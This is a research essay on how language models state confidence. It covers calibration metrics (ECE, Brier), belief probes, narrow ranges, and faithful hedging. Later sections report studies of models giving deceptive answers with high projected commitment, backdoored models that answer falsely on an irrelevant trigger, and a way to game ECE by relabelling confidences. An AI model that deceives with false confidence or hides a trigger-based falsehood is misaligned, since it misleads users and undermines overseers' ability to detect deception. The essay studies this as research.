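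The models' preference for high numbers over low ones was concentrated in a small part of the network. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Steering the ten most important components cut the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Zhao and colleagues describe these connections as inflating the models' confidence, but a mistaken credence would look much the same. Someone convinced that Tarantino directed *Fight Club* should have low confidence in the answer "Fincher". The researchers selected cases where the right answer got a lower rating, so some of the connections may carry the models' mistaken credences rather than inflate their confidence.

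The improvement in calibration doesn't settle this either. A model that is right 20% of the time can get a calibration error of zero by stating 20% for every answer. Its average Brier penalty would be $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the steered Llama model's was 0.161. So the intervention may have lowered the model's stated confidence without making it a better guide to which answers are right.

### What a belief would have to do

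These disputes are hard to resolve without a standard for when an internal state counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose one. With people, economists can offer bets or pay according to a proper scoring rule. A model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about it. But researchers can read and change every number in the network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that meets four requirements, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

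- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. If it comes in degrees, it does well under a proper scoring rule.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

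To illustrate use, they imagine a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the model's internal representation so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

Meeting the accuracy requirement alone isn't enough. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to be accurate on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes must have picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the training sentences.

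Other probes had looked for coherence instead, but many properties besides truth are coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" roughly obeys the same rules as truth, since people who believe a claim usually reject its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite evidence against uniformity. The direction that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities.

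Newer probes haven't removed the difficulty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and proposes a probe with more than two categories. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. A detector based on the models' written reasoning still scored 82%, but partly because Cooney had also used that reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

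### From a cause to a report

Kumaran and colleagues' signal meets some of these requirements. It has some accuracy, and it appeared with trivia, mathematics and general knowledge. The model also uses it, at least when rating its confidence, and Kumaran changed Gemma 4's later abstentions by steering along a direction linked to stated confidence. The largest gap is coherence, because none of these experiments tested whether a model with a signal of 0.62 for "Fincher directed it" has one of about 0.38 for "Someone else directed it".

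An internal state can influence the stated number without being a credence. Suppose a weather forecaster states higher probabilities after drinking coffee. An experimenter could raise and lower her numbers by changing the dose, and might find caffeine in her blood before anyone asked for a forecast. Her forecasts still wouldn't report her caffeine level, and caffeine isn't a belief about rain. Steering experiments show that an internal state is a cause of the number, but what the state represents depends on how it responds to evidence and what else it affects.

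One set of tests on a single signal could close most of this gap. Suppose a model's signal that Fincher directed the film is 0.62, and researchers raise it to 0.9 without changing the prompt. If the signal is a credence, the model's stated confidence in Fincher should rise to about 90%, and its confidence that someone else directed the film should fall to about 10%. The model should also stop declining to answer when a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, because answering then raises the expected score only if the credence is above 75%.

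If the researchers then raise the penalty to 19 points, so that answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 95%, the model should stop answering while the signal and the stated number stay the same. If the signal measured only readiness to commit to an answer, it would fall when the model stopped answering. Showing the model the film's credits should raise the signal even if nothing is at stake. The same method of reading the signal would also have to work for other subjects and for negated sentences.

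These tests could show that the model has a credence, but the stated number must also match that credence when nobody intervenes. If the signal is 0.62 and the model usually writes "95%", the model has a credence but misreports it.

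## How should calibration be scored under each reading?

Suppose tests like these showed that a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of its answers to 100 questions, and 60 of the answers are right. The model's credences are then perfectly calibrated. Its outputs can still score very well or very badly, depending on what it writes and what we take the outputs to be.

### One hundred answers at 60%

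| Output | Read as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bare answer | A guess | All 100 are the best available pick |
| The bare answer | An assertion, under the truth norm | 40 are improper |
| The bare answer | An assertion, under the knowledge norm | All 100 are improper |
| "60%" | An estimate of the truth-value | Off by 0 points, Brier score 0.24 |
| "95%" | An estimate of the truth-value | Off by 35 points, Brier score 0.36 |
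| "95%" | A report of the model's credence | All 100 are false |
| The same answer in every run | An expectation about the model's own text | Exactly right |
| The same answer in every run | The chance that the answer is true | Off by 40 points, Brier score 0.40 |

The guesses are faultless because no other answer was more probable, and anyone who makes 100 guesses at 60% confidence should expect 40 to be wrong. A test that deducts points for errors might give the model a negative total, which would be a reason to abstain rather than to pick different answers. Under the knowledge norm, even the 60 true assertions are improper, because a 40% chance of error is too high for knowledge.

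The Brier scores are averages over the right and wrong answers. For "60%" and "95%" they are

$$0.6\times 0.4^2 + 0.4\times 0.6^2 = 0.24 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times 0.05^2 + 0.4\times 0.95^2 \approx 0.36$$

A model that wrote "50%" every time would score 0.25, so "95%" is worse than a number with no information in it.

If only 45 of 100 answers had been right, "60%" would still have been a true report of the model's credence, but it would have been 15 points too high as an estimate.

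### What calibration error leaves out

The calibration error that Damani and colleagues and most other researchers report is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It weights the gap in each confidence band by the number of answers in the band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in band $b$. If the model writes "95%" every time, all 100 answers fall in one band and the error is $|0.60 - 0.95| = 0.35$.

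ECE gives a perfect score to a model that always states its average accuracy, which made Zhao and colleagues' steering results hard to interpret. Here are three models that each get 60 answers right. The last two get 45 right on one half of the questions and 15 on the other.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Right answer rated above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 50% (chance) |
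| 90% on the better half, 30% on the other | 0 | 0.15 | 81% |
| 95% on the better half, 90% on the other | 0.33 | 0.33 | 81% |

The last column measures *discrimination*, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a record of past answers can repair bad calibration by relabelling. If we replace "95%" with "90%" and "90%" with "30%", the model in the bottom row becomes the one above it. But relabelling can't improve discrimination if a model gives every answer 60% confidence.

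The Brier score reflects both properties. If we group the answers by stated confidence, with a share $w_b$ of the answers in group $b$ and an overall accuracy of $a$, it equals

$$\sum_b w_b(\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b w_b(\text{accuracy}_b-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first sum is the penalty for miscalibration, and the second is the reward for discrimination. The last term is the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy every time. For the model in the middle row, the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

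A developer could exploit the weakness in ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a procedure that replaces a system's confidence in every answer with the system's average accuracy on other data. The answers stay the same, so readers could not detect the replacement from a paper that reports only accuracy and calibration error.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that, under ECE and the other calibration measures known until then, always predicting the average can get a lower expected error than reporting the true probabilities, because of chance variation. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives ten events a probability of 5%, ten a probability of 15%, and so on up to 95%. With only ten events in each band, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points. A forecaster who says "50%"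 for all 100 events has one large band and an average gap of about 3 points. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the honest forecaster, with 0.17 against 0.25.

ECE and the Brier score also rank confidence estimates differently in practice. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to output a confidence, using the average accuracy of a whole band of answers as the target. For Gemma 2 9B on science questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe's Brier score was worse, at 0.122 against 0.107, so it must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

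The choice among proper scoring rules seems to matter less. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training a forecasting model with the logarithmic or Brier rule lowered its Brier score by 0.021, and training with the spherical rule lowered it by 0.018. These improvements are relative to the original model, so they don't show how an improper rule would have done.

### Fifteen models and one volunteer

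Early comparisons relied heavily on ECE. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often too high but tended to improve as models became more capable.

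Tian and colleagues' ranking of the two signals doesn't hold for every model. When Zhang and colleagues gave trivia questions to the small model Llama 3.1 8B, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.22, compared with 0.06 for a length-normalized token probability. After the researchers tried to talk the model out of its answers, the two ECEs rose to 0.42 and 0.26.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score as their main measure. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and kept them private so that models could not have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave the probability that each answer was right. A human volunteer with internet access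 did the same once, with a minute per question.

These are some of the results. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score that each would have got by stating its average accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | With constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
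| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, while Opus 4.6's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but nearly matched their Brier score, because the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of the three. ECE and the Brier score also rank some models differently. Sonnet 4.5 has a lower ECE than Opus 4.5 but a higher Brier score.

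ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875, which is the expected score for picking an option at random and stating 25%. Five of the fifteen models did worse. That sounds damning, but the honest model with 60 right answers out of 100 would also do worse, since it scores 0.24. Random picks at 25% score well because they are usually wrong and come with low confidence. Constant confidence is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Opus 4.1 was somewhat informative, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke even, and only Flash-Lite was clearly worse than a model that stated its average accuracy every time.

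The benchmark also scores a refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence, so a model that refused every question would have beaten those five. A Brier score for a model's confidence in its own answer should therefore be reported alongside accuracy or combined with it, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, which adds a point for each right answer.

On the unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models tended to state 25% but were right far more often than that, so their percentages were too low as estimates. The prompt may be partly to blame, because it told the models that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". A model could have written "25" to mean "I'm guessing" without estimating anything.

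### Hard questions and easy ones

The preregistered study in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the results varied widely. On logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, GPT-4o stated 86% and was right 36% of the time. On science trivia, OpenAI's o3 stated 83% and was right 98% of the time.

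Questions also differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty directly. The model is given an American's sex and current age. It must predict the person's age at death and state the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers could compare the stated probability with the real one instead of with a single outcome.

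| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. Psychologists have long found this *hard-easy effect* in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does, so it doesn't require a tendency to boast. A model that always wrote "60%" would be overconfident on any set of questions where it got fewer than 60% right and underconfident where it got more right. The 9-point average overconfidence therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, and it would have been smaller with more easy questions.

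Some models in the study had nearly constant confidence. For each percentage-point drop in the best achievable chance of success, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost a full point, so its confidence hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by about 0.05 points. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval, compared with 0.15 for the six others. Part of that advantage may come from memory, because 72% of DeepSeek-R1's responses showed clear signs that it had memorized the actual life tables. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses without such signs.

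Confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating. One of the six question sets presented ready-made answers to the models as their own, and 52% of these answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%, and o3 gave them 54%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares confidence in answers attributed to the model and to the user, using four-option questions. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average instead of 100%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the options came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%. Scoring only one answer per question can't show that confidence in the other answers is also too high.

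### Is a narrow range a mistake?

When a user asks for a 90% range, the user sets the confidence level and the model produces the range. Its ranges should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

Models' ranges are usually too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about future quantities and let them search an archive of news articles. The 90% ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, contained it 61.5% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked small models for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time.

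People are overconfident too. In *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, Cevolani and Coraci cite experiments in which people were asked for 90% or 95% confidence ranges but gave ranges that warranted only 60%, 40% or even 20% confidence.

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people who give narrow ranges may not be overconfident. A narrow range is more informative because it rules out more values, so a person who is guessing may give one without being 90% sure of it.

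Their formula shows how large the effect can be. One of Qin and Andriushchenko's questions was how many million ounces short the silver market would be in 2025. Suppose a forecaster divides the range from 0 to 200 into ten bands of 20. She gives a 30% probability to 100–120, 20% to each band next to it, 10% to each of the next two, and 2% to each of the remaining five.

| Range | Probability | Share ruled out | Value at J = 2 | Value at J = 5 |
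|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–120 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| 80–140 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 1.14 | **2.16** |
| 60–160 | 0.90 | 0.5 | **1.27** | 2.01 |
| 0–200 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $J = 5$, the value at which "Yale or Harvard" was the best guess about Latif, her best guess is a range she thinks is only 70% likely to contain the answer. If she answered this way whenever someone asked for a 90% range, she would look badly overconfident even if her credences were perfect.

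Some evidence from models fits this account. A guesser might pay little attention to the requested percentage, and when Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges, its answers contained the truth 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. The researchers also built ranges from the token probabilities that the model assigned to different answers. These contained the truth 85%, 89% and 90% of the time, so the network's distribution was wider than the stated ranges.

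In LifeEval, the question fixes the width of the range, so a model gains nothing by being narrow. On average, models gave an 80.5% chance of being right to within 20 years, when the actual chance was 92%. A 90% range built from the same credences would have been wider, and would have contained the truth more than 92% of the time. But the models were far too confident about a margin of one year, and a wish to be informative can't explain that, because the width was fixed there too.

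The requested percentage does have some effect on models' ranges. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, compared with 75% when they named 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 67% to 74%. Three other models widened their ranges as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, though by too little.

In the rival explanation from Epstein and colleagues, the "perception tunnel", a model works with only a slice of its distribution in each run and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 66% of the probability, a range covering 90% of the slice contains the truth $0.9 \times 0.66 \approx 59\%$ of the time, and a range covering 99% of it does so 65% of the time. This also predicts that accuracy barely rises with the stated confidence, but on this account the model is making a sincere mistake,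 not trading accuracy for informativeness.

Cevolani and Coraci offer a different defense of narrow ranges, based on closeness to the truth. They describe an experiment in which people learned that the US government had spent $22.5 billion on education in 1987. About 80% of them thought "18 to 20 billion" was a better estimate than "20 to 40 billion", although only the wider range contains the true figure. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't explain this preference, because it gives every false guess a value of zero. Cevolani and Coraci score a range by the average distance of its points from the truth, which makes "18 to 20 billion" the better estimate.

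This measure can't justify giving a range, because a single number always does at least as well. The average distance of a range's points can never be smaller than the distance of its best point. In their own simulation, with all values from 1 to 100 equally likely, the best answer was the single number 51. Someone who followed this rule would never give a range, whatever confidence level the request named.

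A score can settle how much narrowness is worth. Both Qin and Andriushchenko and Epstein and colleagues graded ranges with the *Winkler score*, where lower is better. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from the range to the true value})$$

The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range. For a 90% range, $\alpha = 0.1$, so each unit of distance adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 point for width and removes 20 if the true value is higher still, so it improves the average score as long as the chance of a higher value is above 1 in 20. The best upper end therefore leaves a 5% chance above it, and the best lower end leaves 5% below. In the silver example, the best range is 50–158, with an average score of about 151, compared with about 192 for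 the range 80–140.

The models' ranges were too narrow when judged by this score. Epstein and colleagues widened them by a margin calculated from questions with known answers. The 99% ranges then contained the correct answer 99% of the time, and the average score fell by 54% despite the extra width. However, neither team's prompt mentioned the score, so the models had no information about how heavily a miss would count.

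The obvious test is to ask the same questions again and state the penalty. If the models were guessing the penalty, their ranges should widen until about 90% contain the truth, and widen again when the penalty rises to the one for 99%. If they were using only part of their distribution, most of the shortfall should remain after the penalty is stated. But if the ranges didn't widen, the result would be hard to interpret, because the models might not be responding to the penalty at all. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive.

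A further instruction would avoid that problem. Researchers could show the model one of its own ranges in a new conversation, present it as someone else's, and ask how likely it is to contain the true value. Suppose the ranges contain the true value 65% of the time. If the model now gives 65%, its credences were well calibrated and the range was a guess. If it gives 90%, it is overconfident. People seem to do well on a similar test. When asked to give ten 90% ranges and then estimate how many were correct, they answered about six on average.

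Even if models pass, the reply applies only to ranges they give without a percentage. Such a range can be a good guess with a 68% chance of containing the true value. A range labelled "90%" also states a confidence, and on Qin and Andriushchenko's questions the true value fell outside these ranges two to four times as often as the label implies.

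## What does honesty require of a stated confidence?

Changing the confidence labels on a model's answers could fix its calibration without necessarily making the model honest. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Suppose a model copies a careful film historian who would say "80%" about a certain kind of question. If the model happens to be right about those questions 80% of the time, its number is calibrated but doesn't reflect the model's own uncertainty.

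Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, raised the same worry about AI assistants in general. They wanted an assistant to be calibrated, but they thought it wasn't enough to imitate "a seemingly humble and honest expert", because the assistant has to be honest about its own knowledge and abilities. An assistant that copies a human expert might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. They wrote that an assistant would ideally also be honest about its internal state, as far as it has that information.

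Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to addition and subtraction questions. The target confidence for each question was the share of questions of the same type that GPT-3 got right. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's average Brier penalty on that test was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen from the training questions. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153).

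GPT-3 couldn't have become well calibrated by copying people's confidence, because different questions are hard for it than for people. It outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at questions like 2 × 3 × 7. Lin and colleagues therefore think a model that is well calibrated on varied questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

However, a model can also become calibrated by learning how often it gets each type of question right. Lin and colleagues mention that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. If a model had no doubt about this answer but stated 30%, it could be calibrated across all such multiplications while misreporting its confidence in this one.

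### Accuracy, faithfulness and not misleading

People who want a stated confidence to be honest may be asking for any of these:

- **Accuracy:** the number matches how often such answers are right.
- **Faithfulness:** the number matches the model's own uncertainty.
- **Not misleading:** the listener ends up about as confident in the answer as its chance of being right warrants.

Each of the invented models below meets one demand and fails the other two. The example assumes that the models have a confidence of their own, which is disputed.

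| Model | Such answers are right | Own confidence | Stated confidence | Listener's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 80% | 55% | 80% | 97% |
| Sincere but mistaken | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Known exaggerator | 70% | 60% | 95% | 70% |

The imitator copies the historian's accurate number but adds three paragraphs of fluent detail that persuade the reader the answer must be right. The mistaken model has learned a popular misconception and states it with the confidence it actually has. The exaggerator's number is neither accurate nor faithful, but its regular users have learned that "95%" from this model means about 70%, so it doesn't mislead them, though it would mislead a new user.

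No number the mistaken model could state would be both accurate and faithful to its own confidence, because that confidence is wrong. A person in this position who learned about her record would become less confident, and could then honestly say "40%". A reward like the one Damani and colleagues used could instead lower the stated number without changing the model's own confidence.

A user deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs the stated confidence to be accurate. Faithfulness matters more to someone who oversees the model. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent it. If such a model had misinformed or malign internal states, it could communicate them early enough for people to act. An accurate number copied from elsewhere wouldn't provide this warning.

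### Honest guesses, estimates and assertions

What a model has to disclose also depends on what it is doing. When it guesses, the user should be able to tell. A model that assigns 62% to Fincher can honestly say "My best guess is David Fincher" without giving the number, because calling the answer a guess lets the user know not to rely on it too much. The same sentence would be dishonest if the model considered Tarantino more likely, or if it were practically certain and called its answer a guess to avoid blame.

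Models often leave out such warnings. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT's answers were wrong 67% of the time, but it used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Honesty requires speakers to give their real estimate. A model whose best estimate is 62% shouldn't say "90%" to please the user or "50%" to protect itself. It may round, though. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners usually treat multiples of five as approximate, so it is fine to call 52 "50", while calling 50 "52" can mislead because it suggests precision. If a model's stated confidence varies between 55% and 70% from run to run, "about 60%" is more honest than "62%".

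An assertion has to be sincere, and most accounts also require adequate grounds. The mistaken model's answer is sincere but poorly supported.

Norms of honesty apply to an expectation, such as a token probability, only when the software or a researcher presents it to someone as the chance that the answer is true.

### Do hedging words match the model's uncertainty?

Most users see confidence expressed in words, such as "probably" and "I think", rather than percentages. To test whether a model's *hedges* are faithful, researchers usually sample more answers and count how many contradict the hedged sentence. If three in ten do, they take the model's confidence in the sentence to be 0.7.

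A model could fail such a test simply because it uses words differently from people. It might say "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, and a user could learn what it means by that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

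The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for new questions from the same set, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for questions from other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who had learned how much confidence "perhaps" conveys in GPT-5's answers on one subject could badly misjudge it on another. For most models, the confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate.

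Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges weren't necessarily the most informative, because its average confidence hardly differed from one phrase to another. If a model used every phrase at exactly 95% confidence, it would have no error, but the user would learn nothing from its choice of words.

The order of the phrases was more stable. In 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between the rankings from different question sets was at least 0.68, where 1 means the same order. But much of this agreement came from treating the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B. Many models thus seem better at choosing when to hedge than at choosing which hedge to use.

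### Faithful to which signal?

Reasoning models are harder to test because their uncertainty can change as they work through a problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared how sure each step of the reasoning sounded with three measures of internal confidence. One combined token probabilities from successive steps, using the network's activations to judge how the steps were related. Another measured how concentrated the network's probabilities were on a few tokens. The third measured how often the model stayed consistent with the original step when it continued its reasoning ten times from the same point.

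The measures of internal confidence often disagreed. On a set of expert questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning averaged 0.55 for how sure it sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its internal confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the measure, so its wording was far too cautious by one measure and about right by another.

Not all of these numbers are probabilities, either. Gani and colleagues divided the second measure by 8 and capped the result at 1 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 10 would have given lower confidence from the same network, so a gap between this number and the wording doesn't by itself show that the wording is unfaithful.

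A model's wording can match its internal confidence and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A small DeepSeek model solved 76% of a set of legal problems and 6% of the expert questions, but its reasoning sounded about equally sure on both (0.67 and 0.68). On average, all three internal measures were within 0.08 of those scores, so the wording was roughly faithful. But neither the wording nor the internal confidence reflected how much harder the expert questions were. These scores describe steps in the reasoning, many of which may have been sound even when the final answer was wrong.

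Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions and concluded that training a model to reason doesn't in itself make its wording more faithful. Prompts that had helped other models hedge faithfully mostly failed with reasoning models.

### Training for faithful hedges

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to choose hedges that match how consistent their sampled answers are. They had each model answer 5,654 questions ten times each. For each answer, they measured confidence as the share of the other answers that didn't contradict it, then added a matching hedge. A confidence between 55% and 70% became "likely", 70% to 80% became "quite likely", and anything above 90% became "certain". They then trained the model on its own hedged answers.

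They scored each answer by

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

where $D$ is how sure the answer sounds and $C$ is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. To get an overall score, they averaged $F$ within each of ten confidence bands and then averaged the bands. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Telling them to express their uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. One of the models scored nearly as well on two other sets of questions as on the one used in training, and its accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

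A model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence can score above 0.5, the score Eikema and colleagues give for such a model. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because $D = 1$ makes $F$ equal to $C$, which averages 0.5 over the ten bands. But a model that always says "it's possible", with $D = 0.5$, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, about as well as the trained models.

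The trained models varied their hedges. One said Woody Allen was "very likely" the director of *Anything Else* and Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to have directed *Two of Us*. The scores show that these models sound less certain than before, but a correlation between $D$ and $C$ would be better evidence that they choose the right hedge for each answer.

The reply about Elsley is also an odd answer to a question about who directed a film. The training data consisted of sampled answers, including improbable ones. With the *Fight Club* probabilities, 13% of samples would name Sofia Coppola, and the matching hedge would be "almost impossible". That hedge would faithfully reflect the model's confidence, but a user who asked for the director would learn only that it almost certainly wasn't Coppola.

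Eikema and colleagues deliberately left the correctness of answers to earlier training, so their method teaches a model to call a misconception "certain" if all ten of its answers repeat it.

### Confidence in deceptive answers

When a model gives an answer that it rates as probably false, the confidence it projects can differ sharply from its confidence in the answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate every answer for *belief*, how likely the answer was to be correct, and *commitment*, how firmly the model could defend it if challenged.

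In one test, Qwen3-32B was told to give a false answer that appeared honest. Among the responses that a monitoring model classified as deceptive, average belief was 0.07 and average commitment was 0.44. Adding an instruction to report the highest confidence it could justify raised average commitment to 0.85, while average belief was 0.05.

The same pattern appeared when nobody had asked for a false answer but the models were under pressure or had conflicting goals. For Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash, average commitment was higher than average belief in the deceptive responses, and slightly or clearly lower than belief in the others. The original instructions weren't the only cause of the low belief. When the researchers showed the models their answers in a new conversation, average belief was between 0.16 and 0.56 for the deceptive answers and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the rest.

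In these cases the answer is the dishonest part, not the stated belief. If a model wrote "Tarantino directed *Fight Club*" and added "5% likely to be correct", readers would have reason not to believe the sentence. The deception works because the user normally sees only the sentence. High commitment isn't necessarily dishonest either, since the models were prompted to judge how well they could defend the answer, whether or not it was true. A lawyer could honestly say she can make a strong case for a claim she doubts.

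Commitment still matters because it correlates with how convincing people find an answer. Readers who compared two deceptive responses to the same prompt, without seeing the ratings, said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Asad and colleagues also trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical answers that included no confidence ratings. On two sets of scenarios outside the training data, its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1, while its belief in them hardly changed.

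Asking a model how likely its answer is to be true can therefore help detect deception. In the scenarios without an instruction to lie, a deceptive response had a lower belief rating than an honest one between 72% and 88% of the time. But the method failed with some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. They behaved as if they believed the answers, so their ratings didn't reveal that the answers were false.

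### What listeners conclude

People can only judge a model's confidence from its output. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about that confidence is lost between the model and the reader. In their first experiment, 122 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

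People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and their estimates were less well calibrated than the confidence the researchers calculated from token probabilities. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, giving the right answer a higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' own confidence. The models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

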